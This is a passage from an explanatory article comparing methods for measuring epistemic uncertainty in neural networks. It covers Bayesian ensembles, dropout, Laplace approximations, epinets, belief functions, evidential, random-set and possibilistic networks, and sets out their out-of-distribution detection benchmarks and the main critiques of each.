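Three length-scales from the observation, the system's prediction is almost the same as its prior. The variance depends only on where the data are, not on the observed value y₁.

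With many observations, the variance equals the prior variance minus a weighted sum of kernels centred on the training inputs. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, point out that this sum resembles a standard density estimate, which places a small bell curve on every data point. Epistemic uncertainty is then roughly a constant minus p(x). This mathematical link between disagreement and unfamiliarity is the strongest support for the view. However, uncertainty calculated this way shares some weaknesses of densities. The distances depend on the coordinates, and D'Angelo and Henning expect the density estimate to become much worse as the number of dimensions grows.

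### Splitting the uncertainty in two

The average prediction alone cannot show whether the models disagree. Information theory offers a way to measure this. The entropy of a prediction, H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k, is 0 bits when one class has probability 1, and 1 bit for an even split between two classes. The total uncertainty then divides as follows:

H(average prediction) = average of H(each model's prediction) + I(y; w)

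The first term on the right is the expected entropy, which measures aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the mutual information between the label and the parameters, which measures epistemic uncertainty. It is how much we expect to learn about which model is right by seeing the label.

| | Both models give 50/50 | One gives 99/1, the other 1/99 |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 50/50 | 50/50 |
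| Total entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Expected entropy | 1 bit | 0.08 bits |
| Mutual information | 0 bits | 0.92 bits |

Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with a drawing that people might label "rabbit" or "duck". Suppose two people label it. If two models both give 50/50, the labels match half the time, and knowing one doesn't help predict the other. If one model gives 99/1 and the other gives 1/99, the labels match 98% of the time, so knowing one lets us predict the other with near certainty. A joint prediction, which covers several labels together, therefore captures epistemic uncertainty that separate predictions miss.

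*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) describes mutual information as expected regret, meaning how much worse the models' average prediction is expected to do than the true model's prediction. This holds when the penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label.

Other penalties give other measures of uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) compares several, including one that counts only whether the top class is correct. If one model gives two classes probabilities of 99% and 1%, and another gives them 51% and 49%, that measure is zero because both models choose the same class, while the mutual information is 0.27 bits. In the paper's tests, mutual information was better for OOD detection. For an ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN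 house numbers, it reached an AUROC of 0.872, against 0.776 for the top-class measure.

### Approximating the average in a neural network

A deep ensemble replaces the integral with an average over a few networks. An engineer trains each network separately, from different random starting weights and usually with the training examples in a different order. The system runs a new input through all the networks, averages their softmax outputs and computes the mutual information from how much those outputs differ. Computation grows with the number of networks, so ensembles are usually small. Paplhám and colleagues use five networks, and *Can we trust our models?* (2026) uses ten. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) uses three, whose training differs only in the order of the data.

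Dropout sampling needs only one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units at each step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving it on after training. In the procedure described in *Galaxy Morphology Classification* (2026), the system passes the same input through the network many times with different units switched off, then uses the mean of the outputs as its prediction and their variance as its epistemic uncertainty. The *Evidential Transformation Network* experiments use 20 passes. Gal and Ghahramani interpret each pass as a sample from an approximate posterior, but Osband and colleagues cite later work showing that the approximation can be very poor. One reason for doubt is that engineers often set in advance what share of units to switch off, regardless of the amount of training data.

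A Laplace approximation starts from an ordinary trained network with weights ŵ. Near ŵ, it treats the log posterior as a quadratic function:

log p(w | D) ≈ log p(ŵ | D) − ½ (w − ŵ)ᵀ H (w − ŵ)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior at ŵ. The right-hand side is a Gaussian centred on ŵ with covariance H⁻¹, so weights that can change without spoiling the fit get a wide spread. A ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, has about 11 million weights, so H would have more than 10^14 entries. Engineers therefore often apply the approximation only to the last layer, which has 5,130 weights if there are ten classes, and may simplify H further. They then draw perhaps 20 or 100 versions of the last layer and average their predictions. All these versions share the earlier layers, so if those layers produce the same features for a dog as for a truck, every version will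 label the dog a truck, as confidently as it would a real truck.

Epistemic neural networks, which Osband and colleagues introduced, take an extra random input z, called the epistemic index. Each value of z gives a different version of the network's predictions. Their main example, the epinet, is a small network attached to an ordinary one:

f(x, z) = μ(x) + s_L(φ(x), z) + s_P(φ(x), z)

Here μ(x) is the ordinary network's output and φ(x) is a set of features from inside it. The term s_P is a fixed random network, and s_L is a trainable network whose output starts near zero. During training, s_L learns to correct s_P on the training data for many values of z. Away from that data, training doesn't force the corrections to match, so the output can still vary with z, and this variation is the epistemic uncertainty. The system needs to run the large network only once per input, and trying many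 values of z after that takes little compute.

On ImageNet, adding an epinet to a network hardly changed its predictions of single labels, but made its joint predictions of several labels better than those of a 100-network ensemble. The network and epinet together had fewer parameters than two of the ensemble's members. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) reports that this advantage persists when the distribution of images shifts.

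Tests that score one label at a time can miss such differences. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) compares methods on problems generated by random neural networks. After tuning, most were statistically indistinguishable from an ordinary network at predicting single labels, but they differed clearly at predicting ten labels together. Osband and colleagues also prove that, in some problems, a model can score well on single labels and still lead to decisions no better than random guesses.

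### The objection from priors

The main objection, already visible in the survey example, is that the uncertainty depends on which models the designer considers and how the designer weighs them. The probability of flight for a penguin that is not a bird was 44% or 9% depending on how the designer weighed two rules that no record could distinguish. If the designer had never considered the one-feature rule, there would have been no disagreement. D'Angelo and Henning make the same point with two functions g and h that differ everywhere. If those are the only candidates and enough data come from g, the system will rule out h and become certain everywhere, including far from anything it has observed.

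The range of functions a neural network can represent does not determine which ones its prior favours. Designers usually choose Gaussian priors over the weights for convenience, and the architecture turns that choice into a prior over functions that is hard to foresee. D'Angelo and Henning fitted the same network under two weight priors that differed in how the variance depended on the network's width. Both fitted the data well, but their uncertainty away from the data differed greatly.

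Their main analysis uses networks with infinitely wide layers, which are Gaussian processes under suitable weight priors and so allow exact calculation. The kernel depends on the activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its input. For the popular ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the prior variance differs from input to input and the kernel does not appear to track distance. The argument that uncertainty is roughly a constant minus p(x) therefore fails. They found similar behavior in networks of moderate width, whose posteriors they sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but relatively accurate method. Better approximations to the Bayesian average would thus not remove the problem.

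They also tested an infinitely wide ReLU network on images, training it to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits. The most uncertain digit in the test set had much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain picture of clothing. Because this compares only the extremes, it shows that the two ranges overlap, but not that the network is usually more certain about clothing.

Good prior knowledge can reduce uncertainty far from the data. When the true function repeats regularly, a Gaussian process with a periodic kernel can extend the pattern indefinitely. In D'Angelo and Henning's example, the periodic kernel had a squared test error of 0.014, against 0.029 for the squared-exponential kernel, but its uncertainty no longer showed where the training data were. A Bayesian could reply that this confidence is correct, since knowing the pattern tells the system the labels of distant inputs. That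 is right for predicting labels, but it also means that low uncertainty does not show that an input is familiar.

### Errors that the models share

Disagreement can also be too low because all the models make the same mistake. Members of an ensemble usually have the same architecture, training data and training procedure. Suppose each member's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. For M members,

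expected variance among the members = (1 − ρ) σ²

error variance of their average = [ρ + (1 − ρ) / M] σ²

With five members and a correlation of 0.8, the variance among the members is 0.2σ², but the error variance of their average is 0.84σ², more than four times as large. Training more members could reduce the error variance of the average only to 0.8σ² and would leave the variance among members unchanged.

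Jiménez and colleagues (2026), whom Paplhám and colleagues cite, measured this gap by retraining models on many data sets drawn from a known artificial process. Because they knew the process, they could compare the reported uncertainty with the actual errors. The uncertainty methods captured only part of the variation between the retrained models and none of their bias, the error that remains after averaging over data sets. Bayesian theory does not guarantee that these methods will capture this bias, since the posterior describes uncertainty among the candidate models and is calculated on the assumption that one of them is right.

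### Controlling the prior

Several researchers have tried to choose the prior over functions directly. A designer can specify a Gaussian process with suitable behaviour and then look for a weight prior that reproduces it. Matsubara and colleagues (2021) developed one such method, the ridgelet prior. D'Angelo and Henning object that these methods enforce the behaviour only over a region the designer picks beforehand. A designer who wants high uncertainty for unfamiliar images must therefore decide roughly where those images lie, which resembles training the network on examples of them.

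Another reply is to make the network's uncertainty depend on how far an input is from the training data. D'Angelo and Henning show that very wide networks with cosine activation functions behave much like a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel, at least on problems with few dimensions. For images, SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) limits how much the hidden layers can distort distances between inputs and replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) restricts the hidden layers in a similar way, but fits a density to the features of the training data and treats low density as epistemic uncertainty. DDU therefore has no set of models whose predictions could differ, and amounts to a density threshold on learned features instead of pixels.

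*Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) offers a more radical reply. It gives up the single averaged probability and instead uses networks that predict belief functions over sets of classes.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Two recent studies tested these methods on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows AUROC figures for detecting OOD images by epistemic uncertainty. The last column averages over images of digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The dropout figures from Paplhám and colleagues are for networks that switch off half the units in the layers that use dropout.

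| Method | CIFAR-100 (Hofman and colleagues) | SVHN (Hofman and colleagues) | CIFAR-100 (Paplhám and colleagues) | Far OOD sets (Paplhám and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.860 | 0.872 | 0.902 | 0.929 |
| Laplace | 0.845 | 0.865 | 0.872 | 0.907 |
| Dropout | 0.829 | 0.835 | 0.837 | 0.893 |
| DDU | not tested | not tested | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| SNGP | not tested | not tested | 0.816 | 0.852 |

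Ensembles beat dropout throughout, and all these methods do far better on CIFAR-100 than Glow's likelihood, which reached only 0.736 even after the correction for complexity. Of the distance-aware methods, DDU comes close to the ensemble, but SNGP does worse than dropout. The ensemble's CIFAR-100 score differs by 0.042 between the studies, more than the gap between the ensemble and dropout in the first study, so training details can matter as much as the choice of method. D'Angelo and Henning add that Bayesian networks have often been only marginally better at OOD detection than networks with no epistemic uncertainty.

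A high score in the table does not show that a method estimates epistemic uncertainty well. Paplhám and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. The spread of these labels shows how ambiguous an image is, so they could calculate each network's regret on it. They ranked 14 methods by how well their epistemic uncertainty identified the images with high regret. This ranking correlated only 0.18 with the ranking for detecting CIFAR-100, and 0.04 with the ranking for detecting the far OOD sets. The ensemble ranked first at detecting CIFAR-100 but eighth at identifying high-regret images, while SNGP ranked twelfth at detecting CIFAR-100 and third at identifying high-regret images.

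The methods did much worse with networks that estimate a person's age from a photograph of their face. The OOD images showed faces of dolls, statues, animals and drawn characters, which have no age to estimate. The 14 methods had AUROCs between 0.480 and 0.675, so some did no better than guessing. A simple classifier using the same features, trained on examples of real faces and OOD images, reached 0.983. Part of its success came from differences in image style, since it also separated ordinary faces from the same web collection with an AUROC of 0.936. But it reached 0.956 when the real faces and OOD images both came from that collection, so the features did contain information about which faces were real. The networks' epistemic uncertainty reflected little of this information. Li and colleagues argue that even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would not solve OOD detection.

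## The view that unseen inputs are uncertain: sets, belief functions and possibility

A wildlife camera takes a photograph so dark that it shows only that an animal passed. The animal could be a bird, a dog or a bat, and nobody knows which is most common. If a system has to report a single probability distribution, the natural choice is to give each class a probability of 1/3. If a biologist then splits "bird" into "penguin" and "other bird", the same rule gives each of the four classes 1/4. The probability of a bird rises from 1/3 to 1/2, although nobody has learned anything about birds. The add-one estimate also depends on the number of categories, but that effect shrinks as data accumulate, whereas with no data the probabilities depend entirely on the list of classes.

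Critics of the Bayesian view conclude that a uniform distribution does not express ignorance. It implies, for example, that "dog or bat" is exactly twice as probable as "bird". It also correctly describes a very different situation, a fair lottery among three cages. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of drawing the ace of spades. The probability is 1/52 if the deck is complete, but an unknown deck might contain duplicates or jokers, or lack some cards, and the figure 1/52 does not reflect that doubt.

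### Three descriptions of total ignorance

A belief function, a tool that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, assigns probability to sets of classes without dividing it among their members. As Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Random-Set Neural Networks*, each set A receives a mass m(A) of at least 0, and the masses sum to 1. Every set then has two values:

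Bel(A) = total mass of the sets that lie inside A

Pl(A) = total mass of the sets that share at least one class with A

Bel is the belief in A, and Pl is its plausibility. Suppose a clearer photograph probably shows wings, and the system puts mass 0.6 on "bird or bat", 0.3 on "bird" and 0.1 on the whole list.

| Class | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| bird | 0.3 | 1 |
| bat | 0 | 0.7 |
| dog | 0 | 0.1 |

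For the dark photograph, all the mass goes on the whole list, so the belief function is vacuous and "bird" has belief 0 and plausibility 1. After the biologist's split, the list has four members but still holds all the mass, so "penguin or other bird" also has belief 0 and plausibility 1.

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that together express a state of knowledge. Each belief function corresponds to the credal set of all distributions that give every set A a probability of at least Bel(A). For the photograph with wings, the probability of a bird ranges from 0.3 to 1. Under total ignorance, the credal set contains every distribution, and the probability of a bird ranges from 0 to 1 both before and after the split.

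A possibility distribution expresses total ignorance by giving every class grade 1. The possibility of "bird" is the higher of the grades for "penguin" and "other bird", so it is still 1, and its necessity is still 0. These grades apply to labels, unlike the earlier grades for bats and flying penguins, which applied to inputs.

All three descriptions assume that the list of classes is complete. Even if the camera photographed a drone, the vacuous belief function would give "bird, dog or bat" a belief of 1. Philippe Smets, who developed a version of the theory, allowed some mass on the empty set to represent the possibility that no listed class is right.

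### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians reply that decisions must still be made under ignorance. A driverless car that detects an unfamiliar shape has to brake or carry on, and either choice makes sense only at certain odds. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued in the 1920s and 1930s that a person whose betting odds break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Somebody with the beliefs in the table can avoid this by setting separate buying and selling prices. She pays at most 0.30 for a ticket that pays 1 if the animal is a bird, and she sells such a ticket for no less than 1. Under total ignorance, the two prices are 0 and 1, so she never trades, but the car must still brake or carry on.

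Smets's answer was to reason with belief functions and convert them to probabilities only when a bet is due. His pignistic probability, from the Latin for a stake, divides the mass of each set equally among its members:

BetP(c) = sum of m(A) / |A| over all sets A that contain c

For the photograph with wings, the probability of a bird is 0.3 + 0.6/2 + 0.1/3, or about 0.63. For the dark photograph, it is 1/3 before the split and 1/2 after it, so the original problem returns when the system has to bet. Other decision rules use the whole credal set to choose an act, without reducing it to one distribution.

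Bayesians can also protect their method against splitting. When "bird" becomes two classes, the designer can divide the prior weight for birds between them, which leaves the total unchanged. But a designer who had started with four classes would probably have chosen a different total, so the initial list of classes still matters.

The full credal set also can't learn from most evidence. Suppose the camera also records ultrasonic calls that favour a bat by 1,000 to 1. The set contains one distribution that gives a bat probability 0 and another that gives it probability 1. Bayes' rule changes neither, so the range remains 0 to 1. Possibility theory avoids this problem. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (Ni, Houssineau and colleagues, 2026) uses the possibilistic form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies each class's grade by the probability of the evidence given that class,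 then rescales the grades so that the highest is 1. If every class starts at grade 1, "bat" stays at 1 and the others fall to 0.001. Splitting "bird" into narrower classes doesn't change this result.

### Evidential networks

Researchers have trained neural networks to output descriptions of this kind for their labels. The best-known method, the evidential network, comes from a 2018 paper by Murat Sensoy, Lance Kaplan and Melih Kandemir. For each input, the network outputs K positive numbers α₁, …, α_K, one per class, which are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over probability vectors. The mean probability of class k is α_k/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of the parameters, and a larger α₀ concentrates the distribution more tightly around that mean. When every α_k is 1, all probability vectors are equally likely.

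The method treats α_k − 1 as the amount of evidence for class k. This gives a belief function with mass (α_k − 1)/α₀ on each class k and K/α₀ on the set of all classes. The method uses K/α₀ as the epistemic uncertainty, which equals 1 when there is no evidence.

We can find the evidence in the survey of 100 animals by counting. The label is either "flies" or "does not fly", so K is 2.

| Bird | Penguin | Records: fly / do not | α | K/α₀ |
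|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 70 / 9 | 71, 10 | 0.02 |
| no | no | 0 / 20 | 1, 21 | 0.09 |
| yes | yes | 0 / 1 | 1, 2 | 0.67 |
| no | yes | 0 / 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |

These values separate a well-studied input from one that occurred once, and both from one that never occurred. Counting fails for photographs, because almost every photograph is unique, so the network has to learn its α values from one label per image. Sensoy and his co-authors trained it with this loss:

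loss = average of ‖π − e_y‖² + λ × KL(Dir(α) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1))

Here π is a probability vector drawn from the network's Dirichlet distribution, and e_y is the vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The first term is small when the drawn vectors are close to e_y. The second term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the network's distribution is from the one that represents no evidence. The designer chooses λ to balance the two terms.

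Training applies this loss only to training inputs, so it sets no target for the α values elsewhere. Andrey Malinin and Mark Gales (2018) also train their prior networks on examples of OOD inputs, for which the target is a flat Dirichlet distribution. Bertrand Charpentier and colleagues (2020) proposed posterior networks, which need no OOD examples. These networks estimate a density for each class over the learned features and multiply it by the number of training records in the class. The evidence therefore falls with the density, but it depends on the learned features and their coordinates, as in DDU.

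### The dispute over evidential learning

Several groups have argued that evidential losses do not recover epistemic uncertainty. The simplest argument is that, without the second term, such a loss is an average of an ordinary loss over the probability vectors to which the network gives weight. An average can't be lower than its lowest value, so putting all the weight on the single vector with the lowest loss minimises it. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, prove that this holds for any number of records. The output of a network at its optimum would therefore show no epistemic uncertainty, whether the network was trained on one record or a million.

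Any spread must then come from the second term. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, calculate what it produces. They show that several losses with different published justifications are equivalent, and that all of them have an optimum that does not depend on the sample size. For the most common choice of prior, their result gives

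α_k(x) = 1 + p(k | x) / λ

where p(k | x) is the true probability of class k for input x. With finite data and a network flexible enough to fit them, the observed frequencies take its place. If λ is 0.1 in the survey, the two α values sum to 12 for every input that occurred. K/α₀ is then 0.17 both for the birds with 79 records and for the penguin with one, whereas counting gave 0.02 and 0.67. Setting λ to 1/79 for those birds and to 1 for the penguin would reproduce the counts, but the designer chooses one λ for all inputs. The reported uncertainty thus reflects a setting in the training objective instead of the amount of data.

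Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, propose comparing evidential methods with a reference distribution that describes how much an ordinary model's estimates would vary across training samples of the same size. They conclude from theory and experiments that evidential methods do not match this distribution, whether the task is to predict classes, continuous quantities or counts. They also list 16 evidential methods published between 2018 and 2023, which differ even in how they turn the output into a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

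One answer is that OOD detection does not need a faithful measure of uncertainty. Jürgens and colleagues accept that a detector only has to give unfamiliar inputs higher uncertainty than familiar ones, which is all that many users of evidential networks want. Shen and colleagues similarly recommend treating the networks as OOD detectors, which may work well even if their uncertainty estimates are poor. This answer justifies the usual benchmark results, but anyone who accepts it must give up the claim that the estimates measure lack of knowledge. It also does not explain why the ranking should be right for inputs on which the loss had no influence.

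Another answer is to change the training target. Shen and colleagues train models on bootstrap samples, which draw records at random from the training data with replacement, and then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of the models' predictions. In the survey, about 37% of bootstrap samples of 100 would omit the penguin, while nearly all would contain dozens of other birds. Models trained on them can therefore disagree about penguins while agreeing about other birds. They report better results than existing evidential methods on the usual tasks, but their method requires more computation and brings back the multiple models that evidential networks were supposed to make unnecessary.

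### Credal ensembles

An ordinary deep ensemble produces a set of distributions and averages them. A credal wrapper, one of the methods that Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues describe, instead keeps the lowest and highest probability that any member gives each class. Suppose three networks give the following predictions.

| | Bird | Bat | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Network 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
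| Network 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Lowest to highest | 0.3–0.8 | 0.1–0.6 | 0.1–0.1 |

The wrapper reports the intervals in the last row. To get a single distribution, it picks the point the same fraction of the way up every interval, choosing the fraction that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Here that fraction is one half, which gives 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. The intervals show that the networks give similar probabilities for the dog but differ on the rest. However, one badly trained network can widen the intervals, and adding more networks never narrows them.

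In credal deep ensembles, each member itself outputs lower and upper probabilities. Their loss is based partly on distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model to cope with the worst of several plausible shifts in its data. Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues report that credal deep ensembles outperform ordinary ones. Like ordinary ensembles, both credal methods miss errors that all members share.

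### Random-set neural networks

A random-set neural network outputs a belief for each of many sets of classes. With ten classes there are 1,024 possible sets, and with 100 there are about 10^30, so the designer has to choose a limited number of sets before training. Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues do this by running the training images through a ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, and reducing its features to three dimensions. They then fit an ellipsoid around 95% of the points in each class and choose the sets of classes whose ellipsoids overlap most. For CIFAR-10 they keep 20 such sets along with the ten single classes, which gives the network 30 outputs.

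Each label becomes a list of ones and zeros. An image of a cat has belief 1 for every set that contains "cat", such as "cat or dog", and 0 for every other set. The network learns each entry as a separate yes/no prediction, with penalties for outputs that imply negative masses or masses that sum to more than 1. After training, the system recovers the masses by subtraction. For example,

m(cat or dog) = Bel(cat or dog) − Bel(cat) − Bel(dog)

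If the system's belief is 0.9 for "cat or dog", 0.2 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", the set "cat or dog" has mass 0.6 (0.9 − 0.2 − 0.1), and the system puts the remaining 0.1 on the full list of classes. The probability of a cat can then be anything from 0.2 to 0.9. The difference, 0.7, is the credal width, which the paper uses to measure epistemic uncertainty when "cat" is the leading class.

The paper compares this network with an ordinary one, a five-member deep ensemble, an epistemic neural network and two Bayesian methods. All six use a ResNet-50 architecture, and the table shows AUROC for four of them.

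| Training images | OOD images | Ordinary network | Laplace-based Bayesian network | Deep ensemble | Random-set network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.931 | 0.881 | 0.938 | 0.949 |
| CIFAR-10 | Intel Image (scenery) | 0.878 | 0.822 | 0.943 | 0.974 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.838 | 0.897 | 0.923 | 0.939 |
| MNIST | KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 0.945 | 0.956 | 0.958 | 0.968 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O (unlisted objects) | 0.543 | 0.411 | 0.554 | 0.604 |

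The random-set network has the best figure in every row, though on SVHN it leads the ordinary network by only 0.018. A deep ensemble scored 0.938 on SVHN here and 0.872 in Hofman and colleagues' tests, which used a different network and measure of uncertainty. Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues used the same training settings for every method to make the comparison fair, but settings that suit one method may handicap another. One of the Bayesian methods classified only 80% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 94% for the random-set network.

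The paper measures uncertainty in these comparisons by the entropy of the pignistic probabilities, which form an ordinary probability distribution and change when a class is split. The average credal width does rise on unfamiliar images, from 0.007 on CIFAR-10 to 0.260 on SVHN. But for a network trained on digits, the width averages only 0.070 on pictures of clothing, on a scale where total ignorance would be 1. The widths on ImageNet and ImageNet-O are almost the same, at 0.238 and 0.272.

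An argument similar to the one against evidential losses applies here. The loss is lowest when the belief in each set equals the share of training records for that input whose class lies in the set. These shares add up like ordinary probabilities, so every set of two or more classes gets mass 0 and the credal width is 0, however few the records. The width is positive only when the separate outputs don't add up in this way. That may happen more often on unfamiliar images, as the averages suggest, but the loss doesn't require it.

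### A possibilistic method

DAPPr, the method that Ni and colleagues introduced in 2026, starts from a possibility distribution over the network's weights. If L(w) is the total training loss of weights w and L_min is the lowest loss that any weights reach, then

π(w | D) = exp(−(L(w) − L_min))

Weights that fit the data best have grade 1, and weights whose loss is higher by 2 have grade 0.14. There is no prior to choose, beyond giving all weights grade 1 before training. The possibility that input x has label probabilities p is then the highest grade among the weights that produce p:

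g_x(p) = sup { π(w | D) : the network with weights w outputs p for x }

The supremum replaces the Bayesian integral. In the survey, the bird rule and the one-feature rule both have grade 1, so for a penguin that is not a bird, flight probabilities of 0 and 0.89 are both fully possible. Unlike the Bayesian average, this answer does not depend on how the designer weights the two rules, but it does depend on which rules the designer includes.

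Finding the supremum for a large network is too expensive, so DAPPr trains a network to approximate it with a Dirichlet possibility function:

g(p) = α₀^α₀ × (p₁/α₁)^α₁ × … × (p_K/α_K)^α_K

This function peaks at 1 when p equals α/α₀. If every α_k is 0, it equals 1 everywhere, which represents total ignorance. For the survey, we can set each α_k to a raw count. The possibility that half of all birds other than penguins fly is then about 2 in a trillion, because 70 of the 79 recorded ones did. The possibility that half fly is 0.5 for penguins that are birds and 1 for penguins that are not birds.

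Training penalizes the point where the network's function exceeds the true g_x by the largest ratio. To make this point calculable, Ni and colleagues assume that a large network can give any prediction for one training image without fitting the others worse. The target for an image with label y then becomes proportional to p_y, the probability of the correct class, and the point with the largest ratio is (α − e_y)/(α₀ − 1). They also penalize the squared α values of the wrong classes. After training, they use K/α₀ as the epistemic uncertainty, as in evidential networks. The formula for the penalized point requires every α_k to be above 1, so the trained network cannot output total ignorance exactly.

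They checked the assumption on CIFAR-100 by forcing a trained network to give randomly chosen predictions for single images. The total loss on the other images changed by about 0.25, against a total of about 320. This supports the approximation but exposes a problem with the exact method. If a network can give any prediction for one extra image while barely changing its loss on the others, then every prediction for a new image is almost fully possible, and the exact method would report near-total ignorance about every new photograph, even an ordinary one of a dog. The trained network avoids this by generalizing from its training images, but the derivation does not explain how it generalizes. The simplified target also depends only on an image's own label, so the amount of data does not affect it.

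DAPPr nevertheless behaved well in experiments. When Ni and colleagues increased the amount of CIFAR-100 training data, its epistemic uncertainty fell steadily, while that of the original evidential network sometimes rose. They measured OOD detection by AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve. A perfect score is 1, but the score for guessing depends on the mix of images, so the figures are not comparable with AUROC. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with SVHN as OOD data, the original evidential network scored 0.791 and DAPPr 0.917. A 2025 evidential variant by Yoon and Kim scored 0.912, a difference from DAPPr smaller than the variation between runs. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, that variant beat DAPPr on both OOD sets.

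Another test used ResNet-50 networks trained to identify 200 bird species or 120 dog breeds. In the table, R-EDL is an evidential variant from 2024, and the ensemble has ten members.

| Training images | OOD images | Ordinary network | Random-set network | R-EDL | DAPPr | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | ImageNet-O | 0.852 | 0.851 | 0.894 | 0.895 | 0.890 |
| Birds | Textures | 0.652 | 0.616 | 0.678 | 0.678 | 0.713 |
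| Birds | Places | 0.367 | 0.451 | 0.557 | 0.594 | 0.472 |
| Dogs | ImageNet-O | 0.943 | 0.933 | 0.951 | 0.955 | 0.968 |
| Dogs | Textures | 0.823 | 0.813 | 0.820 | 0.824 | 0.858 |
| Dogs | Places | 0.662 | 0.679 | 0.787 | 0.788 | 0.759 |

DAPPr and R-EDL are within 0.004 of each other in five of the six rows, so possibility theory shows little gain over the best evidential variant here. The random-set network does worse than an ordinary network in four rows, although it led every comparison in its own paper.

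The added penalty matters more than the theory behind the rest of the loss. Without the penalty, DAPPr's average over the three OOD sets falls from 0.722 to 0.537 for birds and from 0.855 to 0.730 for dogs. The ordinary network does better than this, averaging 0.624 for birds and 0.809 for dogs. Ni and colleagues introduce the penalty to stop evidence from growing without limit and do not derive it from the possibilistic posterior.

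In conference slides from 2026, Ni and colleagues also report results for the language model Mistral-7B, which they fine-tuned on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The OOD inputs were questions from three similar collections. Ordinary fine-tuning gave AUROCs between 0.533 and 0.637, the best evidential variant reached 0.839 to 0.943, and DAPPr reached 0.902 to 0.951. However, many of the OOD questions also concern science or everyday knowledge, so detecting that they come from another collection does not show that the model would answer them wrongly.

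### The case for "epistemic AI"

In a 2025 position paper, Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues argue that AI research should adopt such methods generally, under the name "epistemic AI". In their view, a system should begin by treating its task as completely unknown and let the data reduce that ignorance. They want researchers to generalize probability to intervals, credal sets and random sets, but not to abandon Bayesian methods. They accept that Bayesian models with priors over priors can also represent epistemic uncertainty, though these models require a great deal of computation.

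Its theoretical case depends on the claim that a single distribution cannot separate ignorance from knowledge of equal chances. The splitting example supports this claim. The paper also wrongly claims that Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice for representing little knowledge, changes when one rewrites the parameters. Harold Jeffreys designed the prior to avoid this problem, though the criticism does apply to uniform priors.

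The experimental support comes mainly from image classification. The paper compares four "epistemic" methods (random-set networks, credal deep ensembles, the credal wrapper and networks that output probability intervals) with two Bayesian methods, two ensemble methods and an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, the four score higher as a group on OOD detection and give more accurate and better calibrated predictions. The researchers who made this comparison developed all four methods with their collaborators. The advantage also seems to depend on the data and the training set-up, since random-set networks did less well in Ni and colleagues' tests. Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that standard metrics do not apply directly to sets of distributions and that researchers have not agreed on a measure for comparing these sets with ordinary probabilities.

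## The view that unseen inputs should be left unranked

The surveyor's counts give her no reason to rank bats above or below flying penguins. Supporters of this view add that she would also need a reason to call the two equally plausible. A tie is a definite claim, because anything more plausible than one of them must also be more plausible than the other. Without evidence for any of these claims, she should leave the two uncompared.

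d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, reach a similar conclusion from logic. They treat a training set as a list of facts, such as "image 1 shows a cat". Many ways of labelling the unseen images are consistent with the list, and logic gives no reason to prefer one of them. Learning methods choose among them by assuming that similar inputs have similar labels, an assumption the paper calls "extra-logical".

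However, the counts support some comparisons. If bats were as common as flying birds, the chance that all 70 records of bats or flying birds would be birds is about 1 in 10^21. The same calculation gives 1 in 512 for the nine flightless birds and 1 in 2 for the single penguin. The surveyor can therefore rank bats below flying birds, and probably below flightless birds, but she can't rank them against penguins or the other unseen combinations. The view is most convincing for these last comparisons. Whole images rarely recur, so counts hardly ever support a comparison between them.

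### Ties and missing comparisons

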